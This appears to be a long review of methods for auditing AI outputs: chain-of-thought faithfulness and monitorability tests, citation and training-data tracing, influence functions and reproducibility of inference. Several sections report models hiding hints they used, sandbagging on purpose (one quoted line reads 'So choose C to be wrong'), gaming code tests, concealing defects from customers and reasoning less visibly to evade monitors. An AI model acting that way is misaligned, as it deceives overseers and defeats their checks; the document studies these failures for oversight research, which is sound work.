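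| Visual pattern | A symbol beside the right answer in every worked example, and beside C in the new question |
| Metadata | Data attached to the question that lists C as the answer |
| Grader hacking | The code that will score the test, which contains C |
| Unauthorised information | A message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer, C |

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the hinted option, its chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. For the two kinds of hint that involve some misconduct, the rates were 20% for Claude and 29% for R1. Claude's chains of thought were longer when they left out the hint, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

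Some switches happen by chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues corrected for this. If p is the rate of switching to the hinted option, q is the rate of switching to some other option, and n is the number of options, the share of switches due to the hint is roughly

1 − q / ((n − 2)p).

Suppose a question has four options, and adding a hint makes the model switch to the hinted answer in 30% of cases (p) and to one of the two other options in 6% (q). Chance would account for about 3 of the 30 percentage points, so the hint caused about 90% of the switches to the hinted answer. If the text mentioned the hint after 25% of all those switches, the corrected rate would be 0.25/0.9, or about 28%.

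These rates come from models released in early 2025 and may not apply to current ones. However, AISI found that newer models still often failed to mention in their chains of thought that they were trying to cheat on its tests.

The rates also depend on how easy the hints are to use. A model can copy "C" from a hint without working anything out, so it has little need to mention the hint. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that long reasoning is different, because a model of the usual design has to write intermediate results in the text once the series of steps is long enough. Emmons and colleagues (2025) tested this with hints that took some work to use, and the models were much more likely to write about them. A low score on simple hints may therefore underestimate how much the text reveals about a complicated plan.

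### Cutting or altering the reasoning

Hint tests look for a cause that the written reasoning omits. Experimenters can also test whether the written steps affected the answer by altering them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the chain of thought off partway and made the model answer immediately. In other runs, they inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there.

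Writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three of eight sets of questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning than a medium-sized one did.

The researchers also replaced the reasoning with a row of dots to test whether the model was only benefiting from extra tokens to compute with, but the dots did not help. Greenblatt later found that lists of numbers raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores on two-hop and three-hop questions, so that result does not hold for every model.

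In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use a finer version of the cutting test. They stop the chain of thought at successive points, have the model finish it many times from each point, and estimate how likely the model is to reach its original answer. They call a passage consequential if adding it clearly shifts that probability by more than a chosen threshold.

With a threshold of 0.1, only 42% of GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought on difficult science questions contained a consequential passage. For the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, 15% of chains on ethical judgments did. The remaining chains may still have had some influence, because several small shifts could add up without any one passing the threshold.

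If the answer stays the same when the written reasoning is cut short, the model may have settled on its answer first and written a justification afterwards. But it may also have taken the same steps internally, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing anything, in which case the written steps were unnecessary but accurate. If a planted mistake in the reasoning changes the answer, this shows that the model can act on what the text contains, but it does not rule out other influences that the text leaves out.

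### Predicting answers to changed questions

Another test uses a model's explanation to predict how it would answer related questions. Suppose a model answers that Andorra has no coast "because it borders France". Spain also borders France, so a reader who took the explanation literally would predict that the model would answer that Spain has no coast. If the model answers that Spain has a coast, both of its answers are correct, but its explanation did not describe the rule it follows.

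The experimenter writes several changed questions, has readers predict the model's answers from the explanation, and computes

precision = (predictions that match the model's answers) / (questions for which the explanation implies an answer).

An explanation's precision is the share of the answers it implies that the model actually gives. If an explanation implies answers to eight questions and the model gives six of them, its precision is 75%. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) measured the precision of explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found that it was low, and that explanations that people considered convincing were not reliably more precise.

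The readers have to set aside what they already know, which is difficult with a fact as familiar as Spain having a coast. Comparing them with a second group that sees the questions without the explanation would show how much the explanation adds. A vague explanation can also score well because it implies very little, so the experimenter should report how many questions it covers.

### The case for monitorability

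In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI argue that "establishing faithfulness is not necessary for most practical purposes". OpenAI monitors its models' chains of thought for misbehaviour. The researchers point out that every view of a model is partial, including its actions and its activations at any one layer. Someone trying to prevent harm needs to know whether the model is about to cause it, and a chain of thought can reveal this even if it leaves out much else.

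There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning often reflects how it produced its answer. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), OpenAI research from 2025 tested whether monitors could catch a model ending the tests of its code early so that they seemed to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one also given its reasoning caught 95%.

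The monitor in Guan and colleagues' tests is usually another language model, and the result depends on both models. For example, a monitor that cannot read French cannot monitor a model that reasons in French, even if the model reasons faithfully.

Each of their tests needs cases where the right answer is known. Some use programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, so a model whose code passes must have subverted the tests that check it. Others use maths problems that can be solved only with one of a few theorems, and the monitor looks for signs of one of those theorems. A third group resembles the hint tests. In one example, the prompt warns the model that it will not be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity, and the model's reasoning includes "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."

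A wrong answer without such a remark is ambiguous, because the model may not have known the answer. The researchers therefore compare many runs with and without the warning, and in both cases tell the monitor that the model received it. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later released a filter to make such comparisons less sensitive to cases dominated by random variation.

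Their score, outside the tests that insert something into the prompt, is

(share of real cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it correctly leaves alone).

The score multiplies the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches by the share of harmless runs it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and clears 95% of harmless runs scores 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. Flagging runs by coin toss scores 0.25, and flagging every run scores 0. Guan and colleagues use this score instead of F1, a common alternative, because F1 changes with how often a model misbehaves. A monitor that catches 99% of misbehaviour and clears 99% of harmless runs has an F1 of 0.99 if half the runs contain misbehaviour, but only about 0.66 if 1% do. Its score under their method is 0.98 in both cases.

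Most of the leading models tested were fairly monitorable, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the actions and final answer. A smaller model allowed to reason for longer could match a larger model's ability while being easier to monitor, though it used more computation.

### What an audit of reasons loses

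This approach does not establish whether the reasons a model writes down are the ones that produced its answer, which Lenat and Marcus wanted to know. Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications, and the model writes "the applicant's income is too low" before refusing one. A monitor that reads this can predict the refusal. But a high monitorability score for predicting refusals does not show the applicant whether income was the reason, or whether the model would have approved the same application from a different postcode.

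Changing the prompt can reveal some influences that the written reasoning leaves out. For example, a bank's auditor could vary the postcode across many applications, find the decisions that change, and check whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the postcode mattered. This works only for influences the auditor has thought of, and even if the monitor does well on average, the auditor cannot be sure why the model refused a particular applicant.

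Guan and colleagues also found that asking a model follow-up questions, and giving the monitor the model's further reasoning, substantially improved monitorability in many of their tests. Lenat and Marcus similarly describe a user who keeps asking "Why is that?" But the model writes this further reasoning after it has acted, so the reasoning could be a rationalisation of the kind Nirenburg and colleagues object to. It may help a monitor detect misbehaviour even if it doesn't correctly explain the original decision.

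### How training and architecture affect monitorability

Chain-of-thought monitoring works as a safeguard only as long as models put useful information in their written reasoning. In November 2026 OpenAI published a study of what might change this, which examined two proxies for monitorability. The first was the ability to reason without writing, which matters because a model that can complete a task internally relies less on written reasoning. The second was controllability, the ability to change features of the reasoning text on request.

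For the first proxy, the study used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. If p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next,

perplexity = exp(−average of log p).

A model that gave a probability of 1/8 to every token that actually came next would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. The first stage of training aims to lower perplexity, so the link OpenAI found between perplexity and unwritten reasoning suggests that ordinary progress will make written reasoning less necessary, even without changes to the architecture. In the post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same link and calls on all the leading laboratories to publish the relationship for their own models.

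The November study found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase controllability, the model's ability to follow instructions about its written reasoning. Training on text written by other models can increase it too. These findings are harder to reconcile with earlier work. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 models could follow simple instructions about their reasoning, such as to write it entirely in lowercase. They complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and often wrote that they were failing and then continued to fail. In one small open model, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning.

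Both results may be right. The earlier experiment trained a model with 7 billion weights only on mathematics, so its result may not apply to large commercial models, whose training is more varied. Not every model scored low. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at controlling its reasoning than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew because the test did not exist when the model came out.

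OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent, but calls both measures imperfect proxies. The measures test what a model can do, which may differ from what it usually does. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, generally writes out its reasoning but can omit information when instructed to, according to a Google DeepMind assessment cited by Anwar and colleagues. Guan and colleagues measured monitorability directly and found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce it in the models they tested.

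Other direct evidence is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that training on problems with automatically checked answers can make reasoning more monitorable as a side effect, though training on very hard problems barely helped. Reasoning was also consistently less monitorable on harder tasks at test time, which fits poorly with a simple version of the argument that harder tasks force a model to show its reasoning.

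The question became public when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text and that, when Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Ryan Greenblatt called its apparent ability to solve hard competition problems internally "extremely concerning". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "confused reporting" from setting off a race toward models whose reasoning can't be monitored. Pachocki had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which asked developers to measure how well each model's reasoning can be monitored and to publish the results with the model.

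### Training for informative reasoning

If training can make reasoning less informative, it may also be able to make it more informative. Rewarding a model when a monitor approves of its reasoning is the obvious method, but it can backfire. Cheng quotes a Google safety report on a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. The share of reward hacks (ways of earning the reward without doing the task) that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

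Anwar and colleagues instead reward reasoning that carries information about the model's own output, without any monitor. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. If o is the output that followed chain z, and L is its length in tokens, the reward for z is

(1/L) × [log p(o given z) − log(average of p(o given each chain for that prompt))].

Suppose a model writes two chains and the output is a single token. If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If "yes" is equally likely after both, the reward is zero, because knowing which chain the model wrote does not help predict the output.

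The method caps the reward for the most informative chains so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain. Without that penalty, the model could earn the reward by giving ordinary phrases meanings that no reader would understand.

In one experiment, the researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model they had trained so that it often wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, without revealing this in its reasoning. A monitor caught 1.4% of these cases. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The score on Guan and colleagues' scale rose from about 0.01 to 0.36, still not far above the 0.25 expected from tossing a coin. Rewarding the model just for writing longer reasoning raised the catch rate only to 3.9%.

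The results were better for a version of GPT-OSS-120B that hid product defects from customers. It denied the defect in 55.6% of relevant cases before the training and 24.5% after. The monitor's success at catching these denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

The method also helped with a model that had learned to shorten its reasoning to use less computation. On science questions, the method restored 56% of the lost monitorability, as rated by another language model, while keeping 80% of the savings in computation. The ratings had fallen only slightly, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

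Part of the improvement comes from the model behaving differently rather than being more open about the same behaviour. In the coding experiment, the share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, mainly because the retrained model wrote different reasoning, of a kind the model already tended to follow with correct code. This is welcome, but an auditor would learn little about how the original model reached its answers by studying the retrained one.

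The experiments also show that monitorability can improve without faithfulness improving. On the coding and customer-service tasks, cutting the reasoning had a larger effect after the training, and the text agreed better with the output. On three tests of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting unsafe replies, but the reasoning had no more influence on the answer than before. The monitors' predictions seem to have improved because the model less often wrote, partway through its reasoning, that it planned to comply with a request it then refused.

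*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) shows why training a model for monitorability cannot be enough on its own. Monitoring works only if the chain of thought shares some information with the output, but the monitor may still fail to extract that information. A model could also satisfy the training objective by copying its answer into its reasoning. Later experiments tested for this by deleting the copied answers, and monitorability hardly changed. They did not establish whether the gains would survive further training or a model that tried to evade the monitor.

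*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares three ways of training for monitorability. It scores every model with three monitors because a result from one monitor may not hold for another.

### What a failed hint test shows

Suppose a model answers that the capital of Andorra is Andorra la Vella. When told that a professor thinks it is Barcelona, it switches to Barcelona and writes several sentences about the city's importance to Catalan speakers, without mentioning the professor. If the model does this much more often than it would switch by chance, its written reasoning is missing something that changed the answer, and an auditor can't treat it as a complete list of reasons.

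The result also limits what silence can tell the auditor about other answers. Suppose hints affect half of a model's answers, and its reasoning mentions a hint in 25% of those cases and never otherwise. When the reasoning does not mention a hint, the probability that one affected the answer is

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 43%.

If the reasoning doesn't mention a hint, the probability that a hint affected the answer falls only from 50% to 43%. A mention would be much stronger evidence, because in this example the reasoning mentions a hint only when the hint affected the answer.

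A failed test does not show deliberate concealment. Training that rewards correct answers does not specifically reward a model for listing what influenced them. Similarly, a student who changed an answer after hearing a professor's opinion might write down only the argument for the new answer.

When a model's written reasoning omits a hint the model used, the rest of the reasoning may still be true. In an arithmetic problem, for example, a model might take the hint as its first guess and then do a real calculation to check it. The text would omit the hint but describe the calculation correctly, and the answer might have depended on both. To find out whether the model used a particular line of the calculation, an auditor would have to change that line and see whether the answer changes.

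## Tracing an answer to documents and training data

An auditor can test a cited source the same way as a line of written reasoning. Suppose someone asks a chatbot with web search when Andorra joined the United Nations, and it answers "1993" and cites an encyclopaedia article. The auditor can check whether the article supports the answer, and separately whether the answer depended on the article. A model that had memorised the date could give it and then cite any article that agrees. The citation would still help a reader confirm the date, but it would be a false record of where the answer came from, and Lenat and Marcus ask for an accurate one.

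*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls such a citation correct but unfaithful. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of legal reasoning, points out that a model can also do the opposite, inventing a citation while its verdict follows the real authority.

### Does the source support the claim?

The easiest way to check whether a document supports an answer is to search it for the quotation cited. If the words are there, someone still has to judge whether they establish the claim. Al Ameen (2026) reports both checks in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, which compares four language models with a rule-based analyser. The test had 128 questions about each of sixteen invented firms, such as whether the firm was preparing a funding round. Each model received all of a firm's public records and had to support its answers with exact quotations or reply that the evidence was insufficient.

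| Model | Cited answers with an inexact quotation | Accuracy when all quotations were exact | Correct answers that the exact quotations established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 73% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 56% | 3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 21% | 50% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 8% | 49% | 30% |

The accuracy figures leave out answers that the scoring program could not classify as right or wrong. The last column comes from judges who read the cited records without seeing the answer key.

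Exact quotations were therefore weak evidence. For many questions, the right answer for most firms was "no", and firms do not announce that no acquisition is planned. A model could correctly guess "no" and attach an irrelevant quotation. One model cited a sentence about last year's accounts as evidence that no funding round was being prepared. When Al Ameen added 64 articles that stated more of the answers, the figures in the last column rose to between 48% and 90%, so the earlier figures were low partly because the original records contained so little.

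The analyser computes an answer from stored extracts and can replay the calculation. Of the 45 answers it backed this way, 42 (93%) were right, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 98%. Al Ameen had also used the sixteen test firms while developing the analyser.

### Did the answer depend on the source?

The obvious test of dependence is to remove the document. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a document's contribution to a claim as

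p(claim, document present) − p(claim, document removed).

Suppose the model gives "1993" a probability of 0.95 with the encyclopaedia article and 0.90 without it. The difference is only 0.05, but the model may still have taken the date from the article when it was included. Without the article, it could have used what it learned in training or another search result.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, alter the documents instead. They find a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask the question again. In the Andorra example, every "1993" might become "1970". The model used the passages if it now answers "1970", and its memory if it still answers "1993". They discard cases where the new answer contains neither value, and most cases where it contains both.

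In a test of six open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable answers came from the models' memory rather than from the passages they were given. This rate generally rose with size among the five models from the same family. In the four larger models, 89–100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same rate as for answers from the passages.

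The rates depend on how far the false value is from the true one. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, 4.6% of answers came from memory when the experimenters moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A model may rely on a passage in normal use but ignore it when the date is absurd, so the larger changes probably overstate how often it answers from memory. An early version of the test left the true value in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

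Abbas and colleagues tested support checks using classifiers trained to judge whether one text implies another, and these did no better than chance at identifying answers given from memory. They attribute this to the model's tendency to cite passages that agree with what it has written. That would explain a failure on ordinary passages, but here the edit had removed the original value from every passage, so the cited passage contradicted the answer in a way a careful reader would have noticed. The experiment therefore also shows that these classifiers are bad at spotting a changed date.

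Methods that remove passages did only slightly better than chance. The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages, but they mostly detected whether the model could produce the value without them. The 7-billion-weight model could produce 220 values without any passages, yet when it was given the edited passages, its answers matched them for 191 of those values.

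Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how models choose which document to cite. In one example, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan copied four words of this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. When they asked the question again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. The citation switched like this for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

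The result shows that a few matching words can determine which document a citation points to. It doesn't show that the original answer came from somewhere other than the article about Ledger, and the planted words do state part of the claim.

The experiment also shows why such tests need a control. In another version, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The models' new answers cited those passages 79–90% of the time, compared with 100% when no words were planted, so the planted words did not raise the rate. Three models trained with rewards for correct answers did no better overall than the model they started from, although the study could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points.

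### Matching an answer to training text

If the chatbot answers "1993" without searching, the auditor has no document to remove from the prompt. The information came from training, and an auditor with the training data can look for it there. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of tokens of training text for word-for-word matches with a model's output.

OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. A program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, as a person might search a dictionary. A trillion positions take about 40 halvings. OLMoTrace looks for the longest stretches of a model's output that occur in the training text, then ranks the documents containing them by how many distinctive words they share with the output.

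Exact text matching finds copied text well but reworded text badly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a match, leaving short fragments that appeared in many documents. On longer snippets, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than the study's own method did.

Even a perfect match does not prove that a document caused the output. "Andorra joined the United Nations in 1993" may appear in hundreds of documents, and deleting any one of them might not change the answer. The model could also have learned the date from a table or a Catalan news report that shares no phrase with its answer.

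### Influence functions

Influence functions address causation more directly by estimating how an output would change if developers retrained the model without one training example. Measuring the actual change would require a separate training run for every example.

The estimate starts from the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. For a single token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. The gradient of the loss is a list showing how quickly the loss would change as each weight increases. If g is the gradient for the answer under study and t is the gradient for a training example, the example's influence is

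influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ t.

H, the Hessian, is a table of how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. It measures how sharply that loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Dividing an example's influence by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the answer's loss if that example is removed.

Suppose a model has two weights and 1,000 training examples, with g = (2, 1) and t = (1, 1). The Hessian is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them. The influence is 2 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/1 = 1.5. Removing the example should raise the loss by 0.0015, which lowers the answer's probability by about 0.15% of its value. Ignoring the Hessian would have given an influence of 3.

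The formula assumes that training has reached a point where any small change to the weights would increase the average loss. Neural networks rarely reach such a point, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that the usual corrections for this change what the formula measures. The formula can also miss the combined effect of a group of examples. If ten documents give the same date, removing any one of them may have no effect, even though removing all ten would erase the fact.

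The Hessian is also far too large to compute. For a model with a billion weights, it has 10¹⁸ entries. Gradient similarity, the crudest approximation, leaves it out. K-FAC builds an approximate version from smaller tables for each layer. Other methods compress every training example's gradient, stack the results as the rows of a table G, and use

H ≈ GᵀG + λI,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable.

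These methods still need a lot of storage and computation. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compressed the gradients further and applied the method to a model with 70 billion weights. Their most accurate version needed about 1.4 terabytes to store the gradients of 3.8 million examples, and about 14 minutes to answer 1,000 queries. Computing the gradients beforehand requires a pass through all the examples. These examples came from fine-tuning, a late stage of training. At the same rate, storing the gradients of a billion documents from the main stage would take about 380 terabytes.

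### Comparing the estimates with retraining

Li and colleagues used a task small enough to allow repeated retraining. They removed 50 of 1,024 training examples one at a time and trained each version with 50 random seeds. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the removals' effects was 0.40, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. The predictions were informative, but an auditor could not rely on the ranking of any particular document.

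A common alternative is to retrain on many random halves of the data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a version with 100 halves. The tester adds up the influence scores of the examples in each half and checks whether the totals correctly rank the retrained models' losses. On such a test, the best version of Li and colleagues' method scored 0.34 and took under five minutes for 487 queries. A version of K-FAC scored 0.39 but took 20 hours.

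Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the sentences that taught a model a particular fact. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained another after removing the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one part if it was rare enough. For facts that only the first model had learned, at most 26% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both parts, which is still far better than chance among five million sentences. With K-FAC, about two-thirds of the top results mentioned only one part.

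The retraining also shows why a matching sentence in the training data is weak evidence that the sentence caused the answer. The first model had learned roughly 660 of the facts that Wikipedia supported. The second model, trained after the removal, failed on only 261 of them. It may have learned the others from sentences that the filter missed, or worked them out from related text. It also got some new facts right. For example, with fewer mentions of Warsaw in the training data, the model could correctly choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

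Influence functions did better on grammar, where up to 86% of the top results contained the relevant construction. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used 270 retrained models to check its grammar results, but cautions that the scores may not predict the size of the effect of removing a sentence.

Text matching requires the training data, and influence functions require both the data and the model's weights. Most companies with leading models publish neither. A developer could run the search for an outside auditor, but the auditor would have to trust that the data was complete. If a search of an incomplete collection finds no source for "1993", the source may be in the missing part.

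### A graph of claims and evidence

Checking each claim against its source can miss an error in how the claims fit together. In an invented example from *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026), an AI agent reports that its method scores 58.1 on a mathematics benchmark and an older method scores 52.3, but the two scores are on different sets of test questions.

| Claim | Evidence | Result of the check |
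|---|---|---|
| The new method scores 58.1 | A results file with 0.581, and settings that name the data "test" | Supported |
| The older method scores 52.3 | A results file with 0.523, and settings that name the data "test_v1" | Supported |
| The gain is 5.8 points | The two claims above | Invalid, because the data differ |

A reviewer who reran the new method would get 58.1 again and might miss the problem. Qian and Ge propose storing such a report as a verification graph. The graph links each claim to the evidence for or against it and to the other claims it depends on, and records the settings, the tools used and the resources each check needs. An auditor can then start with the checks that need the fewest resources. In the example, comparing the two settings takes about three seconds, while rerunning the method would take about 40 minutes on a graphics processor.

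Qian and Ge have not built a complete system, and the times are illustrative. The graph's accuracy also depends on the program that extracts it. If the agent under audit supplies the graph, it may leave out the setting that would expose the mistake. Qian and Ge therefore propose testing how faithfully a graph represents its source report, using reports with known flaws and others with none.

### Systems that answer only from stored sources

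Another approach is to build a system that can state only what it can trace to a stored source. Cyc worked roughly like this. *An Interaction Language Model* (Ganguly, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example for the physics of diffusion. Given two terms, such as "temperature gradient" and "mass transfer", the system looks for a chain of causes connecting them. A small neural network can propose steps, but the system accepts a step only if it appears in a fixed graph of 635 links extracted from scientific papers. For these two terms, it answers that a temperature gradient causes diffusion, which causes mass transfer, and lists 12 supporting paragraphs for the first step and 5 for the second.

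Ganguly and colleagues compared it with Claude Opus 4.7, which answered without the graph.

| Task | Interaction Language Model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Connect two terms that the graph links (36 queries) | 94% | 92% |
| Decline when the graph has no supporting link (31 queries) | 84% | 0% |
| Handle synonyms, misspellings and unrelated terms (39 queries) | 44% | 85% |

Claude's 0% looks worse than it is, because any link not in the graph counted as missing and the graph drew on only 145 papers. Some of Claude's answers may have been good physics, but others were not. For example, Claude explained how a surface reaction leads to adsorption, which reverses the usual order. Adding Claude as a referee raised the system's rate of correct refusals to 94%, but Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can audit the referee's judgments the way they can audit the graph.

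The system loses a lot of coverage in exchange. It recognised only 1 of 14 synonyms and did not treat "apparent viscosity" as a kind of viscosity. It also failed all eight queries about rare terms, even though the graph contained a direct link for each one. The links themselves depend on a language model, because an earlier version of Claude extracted them from the papers. An auditor can read the paragraphs behind a link but still has to check that Claude extracted it correctly.

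Al Ameen's analyser has the same weakness. It gave fully traceable answers to only 2.6% of the questions about the invented firms. In a separate test, it found 80% of the facts in articles written from fixed templates, but the unchanged analyser found 16% when another model rewrote the facts as interviews, podcasts and analysts' notes. Traceable answers can also be wrong. When Al Ameen ran the analyser on Apple's public records, it named Apple as its own main competitor, even though the calculation replayed without error.

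Zappa (2026), in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, proposes a less restrictive rule. Every statement would need to cite a stored claim or a recorded calculation, or be labelled as an unconfirmed proposal. If the system could do none of these, it would refuse to answer. Nobody has built this system, and Zappa leaves open whether a model under such a rule could write fluently enough to be useful. Al Ameen's analyser already labels its guesses in a similar way. It marked 465 of its 512 correct answers about the invented firms as guesses based on what is true of most firms.

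## Reproducing and recording the computation behind an output

Al Ameen's analyser can replay the calculation behind an answer and get the same result every time. Replaying a language model's calculation is harder. Suppose a chatbot answers "1993" when someone asks when Andorra joined the United Nations, and a month later an auditor wants to confirm that a particular model produced that answer. The auditor has to rerun the model under the same conditions, which include much more than the question and the model's name.

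### What a rerun requires

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, list everything that a model's output y depends on:

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B).

Here x is the prompt, s is the random seed, and M is the model's code and weights. D is the deployment, including the server software and the type and number of GPUs (the chips that run most language models). T is a set of choices about how to carry out the arithmetic, which their system fixes in advance. B is the state of the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together.

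The prompt is all the text that reaches the model, including instructions hidden from the user, and small details in it can change the output. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When a set of test runs lasted past midnight, the change of date alone made up to 37.6% of the outputs differ.

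If the chatbot searched the web, the auditor also needs the search results as the model received them. The pages may have changed since then, and rerunning a tool call that sent an email or deleted a file would repeat that action.

The seed matters because most chatbots choose words partly at random. The model gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ. Many servers then generate a random number gᵢ for each token from the seed and pick the token with the highest value of

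ℓᵢ + τgᵢ,

where τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose "1993" has a score of 6 and a random number of 0.2, and "1994" has a score of 5 and a random number of 1.5. At a temperature of 1 the totals are 6.2 and 6.5, so the server outputs "1994". At 0.5 they are 6.1 and 5.75, so it outputs "1993". At zero the random numbers have no effect, and the server always picks the token with the highest score.

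### Why identical settings can give different text

A model at temperature zero should always give the same output for the same input, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 after each addition, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 101, because 100.8 rounds to 101.

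A GPU splits long sums into parts, adds up the parts at the same time and then combines them. The software splits the sums differently for different batch sizes, and the number of requests in a batch changes with traffic, so other people's requests can change the rounding in a user's request without their text entering it. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the operations a model uses to generate text normally combine the parts in a fixed order, so a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return exactly the same outputs. This contradicts a common explanation that outputs vary because the parts finish in an unpredictable order.

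Most rounding differences don't change the text. When two tokens are almost tied, however, rounding can change which one is chosen, and everything after it may change too, because the model continues from different text. If rounding has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing each token, independently of the others, a 1,000-token output has a 63% chance of changing. Long chains of thought are especially vulnerable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that small rounding differences near the start can change the reasoning that follows and affect a model's accuracy.

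Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 outputs and "New York City" in the other eight.

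The researchers then replaced the operations that depended on batch size with versions that always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 outputs were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

Xin and colleagues have since reduced the slowdown by keeping the fast operations but stopping the software from choosing between them according to the batch. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two widely used servers. They also found that changing only the load on a standard server changed the answers, not just the wording, for 33 of 1,319 GSM8K problems.

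Fixing the arithmetic may not be enough to make an output reproducible, because the parts of the server that schedule requests and reuse earlier results also have to behave consistently (*Vosti*, 2026). Outputs can also vary with the hardware. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs, depending on the model and the task. Their fix, which uses the same order of additions on every GPU, left a difference on only one problem.

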